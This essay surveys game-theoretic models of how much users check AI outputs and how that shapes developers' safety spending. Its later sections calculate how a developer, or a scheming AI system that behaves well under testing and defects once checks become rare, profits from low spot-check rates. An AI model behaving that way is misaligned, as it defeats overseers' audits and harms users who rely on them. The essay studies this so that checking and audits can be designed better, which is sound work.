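# Why users stop checking AI systems, and what that does to developers' incentives to make them safe

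## What checking means, what it costs and why developers care

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, coding assistants and programs that read medical scans give answers that are often right but sometimes wrong. Checking those answers takes time, so users must decide how much to check. Developers, the companies that build these systems, must decide how much to spend on safety. The two decisions may depend on each other. If users stop checking, a developer that spends too little on safety is less likely to lose them, so it has less reason to spend more.

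Checking, which many authors call monitoring, means any act that takes time, effort or money and tells a user whether an AI output, or the developer behind it, is safe and reliable. A lawyer who looks up a court case that a chatbot cited is checking an output. A hospital that asks whether an outside auditor has tested a diagnostic program is checking the developer. *Trust or Check?*, a game-theoretic study of users and developers by Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), counts both as monitoring. Looking up the case protects the lawyer from one mistake, while an audit bears on every answer the program will give, though it is only as good as the auditor. The two checks also put different pressure on the developer, who loses nothing when a user quietly corrects a wrong answer and keeps using the product, but loses a sale when a hospital refuses to buy an unaudited one.

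### When a check is worth its cost

A self-interested user should check an AI system's answer when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss that checking would avoid, exceeds the cost of checking. Kuhle (2026) derived this rule in *AI-Augmented Research* for readers deciding whether to verify a scientific paper, and it also applies to AI answers.

Suppose that 1 answer in 100 contains an error, that the user loses 30 minutes to each error, and that a check takes one minute. The expected loss from an unchecked answer is 30 minutes divided by 100, or 18 seconds, so a one-minute check isn't worth making. Checking becomes worthwhile if the error rate rises above 1 in 30, if the user loses more than 100 minutes to an error, or if a check takes less than 18 seconds. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, it saves the user an average of nine seconds.

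Kuhle's model also lets users decline to use the system. Suppose a correct answer saves the user ten minutes, with the other numbers as before. A user who can check in one minute should then ignore a tool that is right less than 10% of the time, check one that is right between 10% and about 97% of the time, and use anything better without checking. Once checking takes seven and a half minutes, it is never worthwhile, and the user should use a tool without checking if it is right more than 75% of the time and otherwise ignore it. Slow checking therefore leaves only the blind adopter, who always uses the system and never checks, and the non-adopter, who never uses it.

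What someone gives up to check one thing depends partly on how much else there is to check. In Kuhle's model, easier writing increases the number of papers while readers' hours stay fixed, so each check takes time from a more valuable one. As the effort of writing falls towards zero, so does the share of papers that anyone verifies. This reverses if AI reduces the effort of verifying faster than it reduces the effort of writing.

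How much checking a reviewer must do also depends on the tool's design. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks typical of financial firms through four AI models and estimated how much of the output a reviewer must inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When the tool gave no confidence scores, the reviewer had to inspect everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The test was small, and the reduction depends on confidence scores that can separate right statements from wrong ones. On summaries of real fund filings, the scores did this barely better than chance.

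People don't consciously do this calculation before every query. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposed that they weigh effort against benefit subconsciously, and used this idea to explain why giving people explanations of an AI system's answers had not reduced their uncritical reliance on it. It suggested that working through the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone.

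The rule also separates complacency from a reasonable decision to check less. Complacency means checking less than the system's actual reliability and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, from an older psychological literature on people who supervise automated systems, describes it as monitoring below a "normative rate" in a way that leads to failures. By that standard, the user in the example who never checks, and who gets one bad answer in a hundred, has made no mistake. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often an operator in a flight simulation should look at each task, and judged participants against that rate instead of against constant watching.

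This calculation requires the user to know the error rate. Suppose an update raises it from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. The expected loss is now 90 seconds, so a one-minute check is worthwhile, but a user who has stopped checking will discover the change only when an error harms them. Occasional checks keep the user's estimate of the error rate current, a benefit that the calculation for a single answer leaves out. Calibrated reliance, meaning reliance that matches a system's actual reliability, is hard to maintain without some checking.

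### When the loss falls on other people

Even a user who applies the rule perfectly can leave others worse off. Suppose the answer in the example goes into a client's tax return, where an error would lose the client five hours and the user 30 minutes, as before. Together they lose an average of 3.3 minutes per unchecked answer, so the check is clearly worthwhile. But the user still skips it, because the user's share of that loss is only 18 seconds.

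*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a workplace with this gap. In the main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker undervalues catching an error. Workers in the model are rational and have no bias towards machines, yet some hand tasks to the AI, check too little and leave the institution worse off than it was before AI. A slight difference in skill at spotting errors can separate a worker who checks the AI's work from one who doesn't check at all.

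Something similar can happen with AI advice. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) studied a decision-maker who hears from an AI and then chooses how much further information to gather. They proved that the advice never lowers the average quality of the decision when the world can be in only two states, but can lower it when there are three. In their medical example, treatment may be very useful, mildly useful or harmful, depending on the patient's condition. Advice can shift the doctor's beliefs just far enough that further tests no longer seem worth the effort. The doctor is better off on balance because of the effort saved, but the patient gets a worse decision.

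In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the worry to whole economies. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling fast while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, so firms will find it profitable to deploy systems nobody has verified and leave the risk with everyone else. This argument is theoretical and depends heavily on checking staying slow. If tools made checking cheap quickly enough, Kuhle's reverse case would apply. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can do the checking, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

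Checking also benefits other users, which encourages free-riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. Suppose a new version of a product has 1,000 users and a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that would waste 30 minutes of each user's time, and any one of them could find the fault in a minute and warn the rest. On average, that check would save the person who makes it 18 seconds and the users as a group five hours, so each would like somebody else to do it. The incentive to check is even weaker when other people's vigilance already keeps the product safe, because one more check then finds nothing.

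### Trust as reduced checking

People ordinarily say that someone who stops checking on another person trusts them. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust in the same way, so that the less often one party checks on another, the more it trusts them. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described trust in the subtitle of his book *Vertrauen* (1968) as a mechanism for reducing social complexity. People can't work out everything that might happen when they deal with someone else, and if they trust that person, they don't have to try.

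In the model of Perret and colleagues, a trusting player checks its partner every round until the partner has behaved well a set number of times, then checks only occasionally. A user who treats an AI system this way is a spot-checker. If the threshold is three good rounds and the chance of checking in each later round is one in four, a spot-checker makes about 15 checks on a reliable partner over 50 rounds, compared with 50 for a constant checker.

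Philosophers mostly mean something else by trust. They treat it as an attitude, one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes as leaving a person open to betrayal as well as disappointment. The two meanings agree that, past some threshold, more monitoring means less trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with someone who trusts another person to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way. The two meanings differ over machines. The same entry cites the philosopher Karen Jones, who holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents with wills, which in her view include firms. On that view, trusting a developer makes clear sense, but trusting its software makes much less.

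A third usage equates trust with adoption. Bashir and colleagues point out that earlier game-theoretic models of AI regulation treated a user's decision to use a product as the act of trusting it. But you can't distinguish users who never check the product from users who check it constantly by looking at sales figures, and these two groups put very different pressure on the company.

A drawback of defining trust by behaviour is that people count as trusting even if they skip checks because they are busy, have little at stake or have no means of checking. The user in the first example would skip checks even while believing that 3 answers in 100 were wrong. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defends behavioural terms on the ground that researchers can observe behaviour without guessing at its psychological cause. That seems the right trade for studying developers' incentives,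 because the risk of discovery depends on how often people check, whatever their reasons. A survey asking people whether they trust AI therefore measures something different.

### What safety is worth to a developer

Safety costs a developer money because it requires testing and specialist staff, and can mean delaying releases or holding back features. Buyers usually can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one until something goes wrong. So a developer that doesn't value safety for its own sake has reason to spend the money only if customers, courts or regulators would notice if it didn't.

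Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from its customers and could make its product safe for $500,000. Without a court or regulator, the spending pays if customers who bring in more than 5% of those earnings would discover an unsafe product and leave. Because everyone gets the same product, that small group protects all the others. If the group's share of earnings falls to 4%, the developer no longer has a financial reason to make the product safe for anyone, unless a sanction such as a fine or damages makes up the difference. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) reaches a related result in a formal model: a provider puts more effort into verifying its own output when future business is worth more to it, and when more of its users have a lot to lose from an error.

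Game theory studies situations like this one, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If every developer builds safely and every user always checks, any user could stop checking and save the effort. If developers build safely and nobody checks, then without sanctions any developer could drop the safety work and keep the money. Neither combination is an equilibrium. But if users avoid a harmful product and developers don't make it safe, no one gains by changing course alone, and the situation can last even though both sides would prefer a safe product in wide use.

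Users have some leverage in a repeated game, where the same parties meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier conduct. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. A constant checker applies it to a developer by using the system, checking it, and leaving after unsafe conduct. Textbook versions assume that a player sees the other's last move without effort. Perret and colleagues drop that assumption, so a user must spend effort on checking to be able to retaliate.

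In evolutionary game theory, habits spread because people copy others who do better, without having to calculate their best strategy. In the version that both Perret and Bashir use, one person compares results with another and is more likely to copy them the better the other person did. The chance is 50% when their payoffs are equal and, at the usual settings, about 60% when the other person is four points ahead. Among users of a safe product, blind adopters do slightly better than constant checkers because they get the same benefit without the effort, so not checking tends to spread as long as nothing goes wrong. The mechanism depends on people being able to see how others fare, which is doubtful when the result of not checking is an error that nobody has noticed yet.

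### The chain of claims

The argument that careless users make AI less safe has four steps, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Users check less as they gain experience with a system. A fall in checking would support this, but it would not by itself be evidence of complacency, since the system may have improved.
2. Developers gain when users check less, because an unsafe product then loses fewer customers and attracts fewer penalties. This fails if a few remaining checkers are enough to expose it.
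3. Developers respond by spending less on safety. They might not, if they fear a rare disaster more than they value the saving, or if they never find out how little their users check.
4. Policy can change the outcome, by making checks cheaper or unsafe conduct more expensive. It won't if nobody reads the audits, or if the expected fine is smaller than the cost of safety.

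## The repeated game between users and developers

*Trust or Check?* quantifies the claim that developers gain when users check less. Bashir and colleagues model a user and a developer who interact for ten rounds. A round could be one task that the user gives to a chatbot. The developer makes either a safe or an unsafe product and keeps to that choice throughout. The user can be a blind adopter, a non-adopter, a constant checker or a spot-checker, who in this model cuts back to checking one round in four after three safe rounds. A constant checker who has stopped using an unsafe product keeps checking whether it has improved. The model adds a fifth strategy, the distrustful spot-checker, who starts as a constant checker but, after three unsafe rounds, checks the abandoned product only one round in four.

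### What each side earns

In a round with a safe product, the user and the developer each gain 4 units, minus a safety cost of 0.5 for the developer. An unsafe product saves the developer the 0.5 but brings a sanction of 0.1 each round someone uses it. The user's payoff in such a round is −0.8, which is the benefit of 4 multiplied by −0.2. Each check costs the user ε, which Bashir and colleagues vary from run to run.

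These values are illustrative. If 4 units stand for 40 minutes of saved work, an unsafe product wastes eight minutes per round, and the checking cost of 0.1 is one minute. The table gives the average payoff per round.

| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adopter | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Non-adopter | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
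| Constant checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Spot-checker | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrustful spot-checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a blind adopter. Any user who checks leaves after the first round, so the developer earns 3.9 only once, which averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds. The user's payoff from that one bad round averages −0.08 over the same ten rounds.

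All three checking strategies therefore put the same pressure on the developer, and they differ only in how much checking the user has to do. A spot-checker facing a safe developer makes three checks and then an average of 1.75 more over the remaining seven rounds. That total of 4.75 is 47.5% of the ten checks a constant checker makes. The distrustful spot-checker saves as many checks when the developer is unsafe.

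### How many users have to check

Suppose every user adopts the product and a share q of them check it in one of these three ways. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from the users who don't check and 0.39 from those who do, for an average of 3.9 − 3.51q. The two developers earn the same when q is 0.4 divided by 3.51, or about 11%. When more than 11% of users check, safety is more profitable, and the users who don't check also get a safe product.

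For other values, the minimum share is r(c − v) / ((r − 1)(b − v)), where r is the number of rounds, c the safety cost, v the sanction and b the value to the developer of one round of business. The formula includes the sanction and the one round of income that an unsafe developer collects before a checking customer leaves. The earlier example, in which customers worth 5% of earnings were enough, left out both.

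The minimum share of users who must check rises to 54% if safety costs 2 units a round instead of 0.5. A larger sanction lowers the minimum, even when the sanction is too small to deter anyone by itself. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3, still below the safety cost, lowers the minimum from 11% to 6%. Longer relationships also lower the minimum, because an unsafe developer has more future business to lose. The minimum is about 21% when a relationship lasts two rounds and approaches 10% when it lasts very long. Bashir and colleagues write that longer relationships make safety harder to sustain, but their inequality implies the opposite whenever a customer is worth more than the safety cost.

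If the users who don't check stay away from the product, the minimum rises to about 14%, because a safe developer then pays for safety without earning anything from them. The checking cost does not appear in these calculations because it affects developers only by changing how many users choose to check.

### When checking pays for the user

When the product is safe, a constant checker earns ε less per round than a blind adopter. When it is unsafe, the constant checker avoids nine bad rounds out of ten, which adds 0.72 per round before subtracting ε. Constant checking therefore beats blind adoption only if 0.72 times the share of unsafe developers exceeds ε.

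At a checking cost of 0.1, constant checking beats blind adoption only if more than 14% of developers are unsafe. At 0.5, the threshold is 69%. Above 0.72, or about seven minutes on the scale used here, constant checking never beats blind adoption, even if every developer is unsafe. Spot-checking wastes less effort on safe products, so it becomes worthwhile when a smaller share of developers is unsafe. Its thresholds are 7% at a checking cost of 0.1 and 52% at 0.5, but it has the same upper limit of 0.72.

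A worried user can also decline to adopt, which is better than adopting without checking when fewer than one in six developers is safe. This option narrows the range of conditions in which checking is the best choice. When each check lowers the user's payoff by more than 0.6, always checking beats adopting without checking only if so few developers are safe that not adopting is better than both.

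These thresholds depend on how much harm an unsafe product does, and a loss of eight minutes is mild. If the harm were ten times as great, constant checking would beat blind adoption once 1.4% of developers were unsafe at a checking cost of 0.1, or 7% at a cost of 0.5. The minimum share of checking users would stay at 11%, because it depends only on the developer's payoffs.

Once all developers build safely, though, none of the 11% has a reason to go on checking.

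### Where the system can settle

To find out where this leads, Bashir and colleagues use replicator dynamics, a standard set of equations in which any strategy that earns more than the average in its population becomes more common. Users compete with users and developers with developers. An outcome is stable if both populations return to it after a small disturbance. Three outcomes can pass that test:

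| Long-run outcome | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the product, and developers build unsafely | An unsafe product harms its users |
| Everybody uses the product without checking, and developers build unsafely | An unsafe product still benefits its users, and the sanction is smaller than the safety cost |
| Everybody uses the product without checking, and developers build safely | The sanction is larger than the safety cost |

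With the default numbers, an unsafe product harms its users and the sanction of 0.1 is below the safety cost of 0.5. The only stable outcome is then the first, in which nobody uses the product.

The second outcome describes products that mostly endanger people other than the user, such as a program that saves its user time while leaking clients' data. Suppose an unsafe product is worth +0.8 a round to its user instead of −0.8. A constant checker who discovers the problem and leaves gives up 0.8 a round, and so does worse than a blind adopter even if checking takes no effort. When Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with these numbers, users adopted the product almost regardless of its safety, and developers built safely only under strong sanctions. In this model, self-interested users protect third parties only when what harms others also harms them.

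### Whether cheap checking and sanctions are both necessary

Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI will be safe and widely used only if sanctions exceed the safety cost and users are able to check at least occasionally. The stability conditions support the requirement for sanctions, but they don't show that users must be able to check, because ε appears in none of them. If the sanction exceeds the safety cost and everyone already uses safe products, a developer that became unsafe would lose money even if no user ever checked again.

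But sanctions have a weakness too. If unsafe products harm users, the outcome in which nobody uses the product is stable however large the sanction is. In the model, the sanction applies only when someone uses the product, so an unsafe developer with no customers pays nothing, and neither side gains by changing course alone. A large sanction can therefore keep developers safe in a market that already works, but it can't create such a market when nobody is using the product.

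Low-cost checking makes that start easier because the market can get going with far fewer early users and safe developers. If the sanction is 1, twice the safety cost, and users can only adopt blindly or stay away, developers gain from building safely once more than half of users have adopted, and users gain from adopting once more than 17% of developers are safe. If users can check constantly at a cost of 0.1, developers gain from safety once 13.5% of users are constant checkers, and constant checkers do better than non-adopters once 4.4% of developers are safe.

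In the opposite case, where the cost of checking is low and the sanction is too small to deter anyone, the stability conditions suggest that the system must end with no users. But in simulations by Bashir and colleagues, which started with equal numbers of every strategy and a sanction of 0.1, the outcome varied with the cost of checking. At the lowest cost, developers quickly converged on safety, and distrustful spot-checkers became the most common users. At a cost of 0.5, the populations cycled, with blind adopters in the majority most of the time and developers swinging between nearly all safe and nearly all unsafe. At a cost of 1, blind adopters took over, then non-adopters replaced them, and safe development collapsed.

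The cycle follows from the payoffs. While products are safe, checking is a burden with no benefit, so users gradually copy those who adopt without checking. Once fewer than 11% of users check, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones and become more common. As users suffer, those who still check do better than those who don't, so checking recovers and safety becomes profitable again. The cycle continues only if checking recovers before users give up on the product. The more burdensome a check is, the worse the market must become before checking is worthwhile, and the more likely users are to leave first.

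In a smaller version of the model with only three user strategies, Bashir and colleagues obtained full safety when checking was free. This is a special case, because checkers then earn exactly as much as blind adopters on a safe product, so nothing drives them out. If checking has any positive cost, however small, checkers slowly disappear.

But most developers can still build safely in a mixed outcome if the checking cost is low. At a cost of 0.1, blind adopters and spot-checkers earn the same when 93% of developers are safe, and safe and unsafe developers earn the same when 11% of users are spot-checkers. The populations circle around this mixture instead of settling on it, so it fails the test for stability, but nothing pushes them far from it. At a cost of 0.5, only about half of developers in the mixture build safely. At a cost of 1, the mixture doesn't exist, because spot-checking never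 beats blind adoption when the cost is above 0.72. Distrustful spot-checkers, who save effort on unsafe products, can still earn the same as blind adopters at that cost of 1, but only when 20% of developers are safe. Blind adopters do better to leave if that share falls below 17%, only slightly lower, which fits the collapse in the simulation.

Bashir and colleagues consider such mixtures as possible outcomes but rule them out. They reject the mixture of blind adopters and constant checkers because it would require more than 100% of developers to be safe. That is correct when an unsafe product still benefits its users. When the product harms them, as in the default case, the same formula gives 86% at a checking cost of 0.1, so the mixture is possible. Including it removes most of the conflict between the stability conditions and the simulations.

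A second set of simulations used populations of 100 users and 100 developers, where chance played a role and a user or developer occasionally tried a new strategy. Spot-checkers and distrustful spot-checkers were the most common users when a check cost less than about 0.2. At a cost of 0.1, adoption was high even under weak sanctions. At costs of 0.5 and 1, these strategies lost their advantage, and users either adopted without checking or did not adopt, depending on the size of the sanction. Letting users spot-check raised adoption at every checking cost.

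In this model, a large enough sanction can preserve safety even if users never check. When the sanction is too small for that, users can still preserve a good deal of safety if checking takes little effort. Having both makes safety easier to reach and keep, which is a good reason to want both but doesn't show that each is necessary.

### Users and developers who learn from their own results

Bashir and colleagues also ran the game with Q-learning, in which participants learn from their own results instead of copying others. Each participant kept an estimate of what every strategy earns. The simulation matched 100 users with 100 developers at random. After each game, a participant moved its estimate for the strategy it had just used 5% of the way towards the latest result. It chose the strategy with the highest estimate 95% of the time and otherwise picked one at random. The sanction was again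 0.1, and the results are averages over ten runs.

When checking did not reduce users' payoff, developers learned to build safely, and users divided about evenly among the four strategies that involve adopting the product. When each check reduced the payoff by 1, blind adoption grew, but enough spot-checkers remained to keep developers building safely. At 1.5, spot-checking declined and more developers built unsafe products. At 2, which is half the benefit of the product, constant checkers and spot-checkers disappeared, developers built unsafe products, and users abandoned them.

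So safety survived at a checking cost of 1, where it had collapsed under copying. Slow learning may be part of the reason. A user that has settled on spot-checking tries blind adoption only about once in 100 games and moves its estimate by 5% each time, so it can take thousands of games to learn that not checking gives a higher payoff. Real habits may persist in the same way, but a longer run might have ended differently.

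Experimentation also affects safety. With a high exploration rate, 56% of development was still safe at a checking cost of 2. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so if users picked at random 20% of the time, 12% of them would be checking at any moment, just above the minimum share. People who check out of curiosity could have the same effect in a real market. However, the 56% includes developers that were also picking at random, and it is far from reliable safety.

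### Developers that earn trust and then exploit it

*Trust or Check?* doesn't give developers the option of behaving well until users relax and then cutting corners. This omission is surprising because the model builds on *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), which introduced both the spot-checker and an opponent designed to exploit it. The opponent cooperates until the spot-checker stops checking every round, and then defects for good.

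Their model is symmetric: both parties choose from the same strategies and earn payoffs by the same rules. Each round is a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1, and if both defect, neither gets anything. In their example of a sales chatbot, the chatbot cooperates by recommending what suits the customer and defects by pushing an expensive product or warranty, while the customer cooperates by using the chatbot and defects by insisting on a human. The model has a single population in which anyone can copy anyone else, which fits people trading with each other better than customers facing a company. The main improvement in the 2026 model is that it separates the two groups.

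The exploiter gains more when its partner spot-checks less often. Relationships in this model last 50 rounds on average, and the partner starts to trust the exploiter after three. From then on, the exploiter defects in every round until a spot-check exposes it. The expected number of exploited rounds is (1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p, where p is the probability of a spot-check, r the number of rounds and θ the number of rounds before trust. The exploiter profits for about four rounds if the partner checks 25% of the time, and for about 21 if the partner checks 4% of the time.

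An exploiter whose partner spot-checks 25% of the time gets about four good rounds before losing that partner. With a checking cost of 0.25, the exploiter earns about 10 units over 50 rounds, while a spot-checker who cooperates throughout earns about 46. At a spot-check rate of 4%, the exploiter earns 45 and the cooperator 49. Exploitation becomes the better choice only when the rate falls below about 3.5%. Fairly light checking therefore deters this kind of exploitation, provided the relationship is long and checks are always accurate.

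Han and colleagues found that trusting strategies did best with an intermediate rate of spot-checking. Checking more often wasted effort, and checking less often gave exploiters too many rounds without being checked. When checking took little effort and spot-checkers were careless, their presence reduced cooperation because exploiters spread at the expense of everyone else. Players who checked every round would have avoided this problem.

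Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying the game's payoffs while leaving the cost of checking unchanged. With relationships of about 20 rounds, nearly everyone defected when the stakes were very low, because the benefit of checking was too small relative to its cost. Spot-checkers did best at medium stakes, and exploiters did best at very high stakes, where a single betrayal brought a very large gain. In longer relationships, spot-checkers remained the most common even at high stakes. However, the model keeps the spot-check rate fixed, while real users would presumably check more carefully when they had more to lose.

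Perret and colleagues extended this model to games with less temptation to defect, including the stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other does, and the snowdrift game, in which each would rather do all the work than leave it undone. Spot-checking was common in all of these games. It increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was strong, and it had little effect in the stag hunt, where players who cooperated without ever checking soon did just as well. Reducing the spot-check rate from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. How much users can safely reduce their checking therefore depends on how much a developer would gain by defecting.

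Perret and colleagues also allowed for honest mistakes, which *Trust or Check?* leaves out. A constant checker treats every mistake as a betrayal, so when two of them meet, one mistake ends their cooperation. A spot-checker misses many mistakes because it doesn't check every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, spot-checking helped cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds.

Even a careful developer's AI product sometimes fails. Suppose it visibly fails in 2% of rounds and a user leaves after seeing one failure. Over ten rounds, a user who checks constantly would have an 18% chance of leaving, and one who spot-checks would have a 9% chance. Heavy checking can therefore punish careful developers unless users judge them on more than one bad answer.

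### Adding the exploiter to the 2026 model

The payoffs in *Trust or Check?* can be used to calculate what a developer could gain by exploiting trust in its model. Against a blind adopter, a developer that builds safely for three rounds and then stops, saving the 0.5 that safety takes each round, earns 37.8 units over ten rounds, compared with 35 for one that stays safe. Against a constant checker, who catches it in the fourth round, it earns 14.4. It earns about 24 against a spot-checker who checks one round in four, and about 34.7 against one who checks 4% of the time.

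If all the users who check are constant checkers, the minimum share needed to keep developers building safe systems is 12%, close to the original 11%. If they are spot-checkers who check 25% of the time, it rises to 20%, and if they check only 4% of the time, it rises to 91%. The conclusion that a small minority can protect everyone therefore depends heavily on the assumption that developers never change course. Under that assumption, a user learns everything from one check in the first round, so checking once and then either staying or leaving for good would do better than all three checking strategies in the model.

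*Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) models a long-lived firm that serves a sequence of customers, each of whom must pay to look into its past. The firm may be good or opportunistic, and only the firm knows which. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its bad conduct lies further back than any customer is willing to look, then exploits the customers who trust it most, and afterwards rebuilds its reputation. A working-paper version shows that this cycle occurs in every equilibrium for a wide class of such games. A good record is weak evidence that a firm is good in these markets, because an opportunistic firm has reason to build one too.

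To exploit trust, a developer needs some idea of when users have stopped checking. Han and colleagues assume that the exploiter knows this exactly, which they describe as the worst case for the user. They suggest that a company might have to spend resources to find out, and that users should avoid revealing it. A developer that runs its product online may already have a good idea, since it can see whether people open the cited sources or accept suggested code within a second. But users start to trust the product at different times, so if everyone gets the same product, any decline in safety also reaches new customers who are still checking every answer. A developer can avoid this problem if it can vary the product by customer.

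Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction* that an AI system could follow the same strategy without its developer's involvement. Researchers call a system scheming if it appears to share human goals while people are testing it but pursues other goals once they stop watching closely. It is then the developer who has to decide how often to check, and the paper discusses what the model implies for the design of such audits.

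### Other assumptions that affect the result

*Trust or Check?* assumes that every unsafe product in use is sanctioned automatically. Real courts and regulators must first find out that something is wrong, and they often learn it from users. Suppose instead that an unsafe developer is fined 5 units only as often as users check, so that if 6% of users check, it pays an average of 0.3 units a round. At least 6% of users must then check to keep developers safe, compared with 14% without a fine. But if no users check, unsafe developers are never fined, so increasing the fine does not keep developers safe.

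Under that assumption, checking and sanctions are both necessary, as Bashir and colleagues conclude. Whether their conclusion is right depends on how authorities discover unsafe products, which they take for granted. Models with an explicit regulator address that question, as does the inspection game, in which one party decides how often to inspect and the other how often to cheat.

The model also treats all users as identical, although a software engineer can test a piece of code much faster than a beginner. This makes its predictions too pessimistic if some people can check easily. Suppose the cost of checking is 0.05 for 12% of users and 1 for everyone else. The low-cost users start spot-checking as soon as about 3% of developers are unsafe, and there are enough of them to make safety profitable again. The average checking cost then matters much less than the cost for the 11% or so who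 can check most easily. This only works if those users use the same product as everyone else and losing one of them hurts the developer as much as losing any other user.

Each user in the model deals with one developer and gets nothing after leaving. If users could switch to a safe competitor, a user who discovered an unsafe product in the first round would gain 4 units in each of the nine remaining rounds instead of losing 0.8 by staying. Constant checking, at 0.5 units per round, would then beat blind adoption once 12% of developers were unsafe, compared with 69% in the original model.

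## Models that add reputation, regulators, journalists and imitation

The game in *Trust or Check?* leaves out much that affects what developers do. Other models fill some of the gaps by adding degrees of quality, businesses that resell AI, regulators, journalists and social pressure. In several of them, developers face pressure that doesn't come from users' own checks. But in nearly every case somebody has to notice when a product fails, and the modellers usually assume that this takes no effort.

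### Losing customers after an error

In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Engin Iyidogan and Ali Ozkes treat safety as a matter of degree. A firm buys answers from an AI model, verifies them and resells them, as a legal research service might. The more effort it puts into verification, the fewer hallucinations (false answers) reach its customers. Customers can't see the effort, only whether an answer was wrong, and each leaves for good after one wrong answer.

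The firm therefore weighs the cost of effort today against the business it may lose tomorrow. It will make an effort e only if

c(e) ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × V

Here c(e) is the cost of the effort, h₀ is the chance of an error without it, h is the chance with it, and V is the value of keeping the customer. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm values the next period's income relative to today's. If δ is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the firm makes no effort, however much customers would pay for accuracy. Firms then compete only on price and the choice of AI model, because customers can see both.

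The condition also implies that accuracy requires a profit margin. If competition pushed the price down to cost, V would be zero and the firm would have nothing to lose. In equilibrium, firms charge just enough to make a customer worth keeping. They also put in more effort when more of their customers have a lot at stake. This is because they compete to offer the contract with the highest average value, and errors lower that average more when they badly hurt more people.

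In a numerical example, low-stakes customers gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 1.5 from a wrong one, while high-stakes customers gain 3 and lose 10. The firm can use a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time or one that is wrong 13% of the time and costs six times as much. It switches to the better model when about 26% of customers have high stakes. Effort levels off at about 1.97, where Iyidogan and Ozkes report an error rate below 2%, but their formula gives about 5% with the cheap model and 3% with the better one.

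Low-stakes customers seem to set the ceiling on effort. With the cheap model, the firm must charge 0.87 per answer to have a reason to make that much effort, which is almost exactly what an answer is worth to these customers. Everyone gets the same contract in this setup, so they limit the accuracy available to people with a lot to lose. In *Trust or Check?*, by contrast, sharing a product helped careless users because a careful minority protected them.

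Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that customers notice every error, but customers can miss some, such as a made-up court case that looks real until somebody looks it up. If customers notice only a share q of errors, the firm expects to lose fewer customers, and the condition becomes c(e) ≤ δ × q × (h₀ − h) × V. The table applies this to the example with the cheap model and accounts for customers staying longer when they miss errors.

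| Share of errors noticed | Error rate if the price stays at 0.87 | Price needed to keep the error rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.04 |
| 25% | 7% | 1.38 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.40 |

In this example, reputation leads the firm to remove about half of the AI model's errors even when customers miss nine errors out of ten. High accuracy is harder to sustain when customers are inattentive. In the bottom row of the table, the price needed for a 5% error rate is higher than 2.35, the value of an answer to a high-stakes customer, so no firm could sell that accuracy.

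Customers who notice errors but tolerate them weaken the incentive just as customers who miss them do. The model has no such tolerant customers, and at an error rate of 5% the average customer leaves after 20 answers. On the other hand, departing customers in the model don't warn anyone, and their replacements know nothing about the firm's record. Public reviews would make each noticed error more damaging to the firm.

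### Businesses between the developer and the user

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add safety training of their own and then compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, damage the firms' reputations or lead to penalties. The provider bears none of this directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

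The firms invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the rivals' losses partly offset its gain for the industry as a whole. Suppose five firms sell products that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the firms aim for a safety level about 53% higher than the one that would maximise combined profit.

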